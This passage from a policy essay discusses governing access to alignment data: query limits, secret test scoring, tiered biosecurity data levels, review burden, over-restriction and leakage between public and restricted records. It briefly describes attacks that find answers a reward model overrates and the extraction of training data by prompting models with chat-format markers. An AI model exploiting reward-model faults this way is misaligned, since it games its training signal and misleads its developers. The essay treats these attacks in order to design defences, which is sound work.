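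If each user were limited to 1,000 queries a day, copying with 100,000 queries would take 100 days, giving the sponsor time to notice. But the limit would also make RLHF impractical, since one of Anthropic's training experiments in 2022 used well over 100,000 samples. The sponsor could instead report only which of two answers is better, so that 100,000 queries would yield 100,000 comparisons instead of 450,000.

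Unlimited queries also make it easier to exploit the reward model's faults. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025) describes attacks that search for answers a reward model scores highly but people would rate poorly. Honest developers can run into the same faults by accident, as Anthropic's experiment with two reward models showed. The sponsor should therefore keep a second reward model that outsiders can't query and use it to check the results.

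For tests, the developer would submit its model to the sponsor, which would run the model on the secret questions and return an overall score without revealing the questions or the marking rules. The sponsor would need to do this on its own computers to keep the questions secret.

A developer who submits often enough will still get a score inflated by luck. Suppose a developer submits 50 versions of a model to a 500-question test, and each version would average 50% in the long run. If luck affects each version separately, the best will score about 55%. With only two submissions, the better one will score about 51% on average, so a limit of two submissions a year would keep this effect small.

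### Security levels for biological data

Biologists have proposed tiered access for data that could help someone train an AI model to design dangerous pathogens. Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*, set out five Biosecurity Data Levels, based on what a model could learn to do from the data. Each level from 2 upwards keeps the protections of the one below:

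| Level | Condition of access | Examples of added security |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | None, though monitoring is optional |
| 1 | Managed access | Access logs, limits on queries, alerts about unusual behaviour |
| 2 | Accredited identity | Physical security keys, watermarks |
| 3 | Approval of the intended use | Secure enclave, decoy records that trigger an alarm |
| 4 | Screening in advance | Facial recognition, detailed records of where data came from |

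The vast majority of biological data would be at level 0. The Cognitive Revolution's *Bioinfohazards*, a podcast episode with one of the proposal's co-authors, puts the restricted share at about 1%. Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026) reports that more than 100 researchers have endorsed such controls. NTI's *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026) proposes tiers for AI tools, with separate criteria for judging whether a user is legitimate.

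A national sponsor could adopt the same default, opening records unless they match a written description of something dangerous. But a single scale of danger doesn't suit the whole dataset. A question about ibuprofen isn't dangerous, but if it's in the test set, even friendly developers shouldn't see it. Contributor details need protection for yet another reason.

It would be better to label each restricted record with the reason for restricting it, because the reason determines when the restriction can end. A test question can become public when the sponsor retires it, and a written reason can become public when its author agrees. The chemist's note may have to stay restricted indefinitely.

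### Problems with dividing the data

Sorting 200,000 records at two minutes each would take one reviewer about 6,700 hours, or roughly four years of full-time work. Bloomfield and colleagues propose that researchers classify data before collecting it and that a committee check their decisions. A sponsor could similarly classify each assignment before giving it to experts. If 3% of the records came from risky assignments and reviewers spent ten minutes on each of those, the work would fall to 1,000 hours. Reviewers should also read a sample of the rest, since a pharmacologist might mention a way to poison someone while correcting an ordinary answer.

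Officials would be under pressure to restrict too much, because they could lose their jobs for publishing a dangerous record, while hardly anyone would notice the harm done by withholding a useful one. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026), an essay by a University of Virginia researcher who otherwise admires the biosecurity proposal, suggests that the proposal might have restricted much of the early research data on the virus. Bloomfield and colleagues would lift restrictions on data about any pathogen causing a significant outbreak. An alignment sponsor could have a similar emergency rule and publish the relevant corrections at once if a popular model started giving dangerous advice. Expiry dates for restrictions and an annual figure for the share of records restricted would also help.

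A security agency making these decisions would tend to restrict too much, and an agency that promotes the AI industry might restrict whatever gives its own companies an advantage. For pathogen data, Bloomfield and colleagues propose an independent board of specialists in AI, biology, security, law and ethics. Researchers would get decisions by a guaranteed deadline and could appeal to a neutral body. Bloomfield and colleagues criticise NIH's committees because their decisions can take months and are hard to challenge. A board for alignment data would also need people who train models, since they are best placed to judge what a developer could learn from a record.

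The hardest problem is that published parts can reveal restricted ones. Suppose the pharmacologist behind P-0417 writes a public correction about ibuprofen and lisinopril, and a secret test question about ibuprofen and ramipril, which is closely related to lisinopril. A model trained on the correction will probably get the question right, so the score won't measure how well it handles interactions that the public data doesn't cover. The sponsor could reserve whole families of drugs for the test, but then it couldn't publish corrections about them.

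Models trained on restricted records can reveal them too. *Extracting alignment data in open models* (2025) prompted downloadable models with the special markers that developers use to format conversations in the later stages of training. Many of the texts they produced were identical or very close to examples from that training. The researchers could confirm this only because the developers had published their training data, but models trained on secret records could have the same weakness. For the most hazardous pathogen data, Bloomfield and colleagues would forbid users to take trained models out of the enclave. NIH has a similar rule for genetic data. Under either rule, developers could not put safeguards built with the chemist's notes into their own products.
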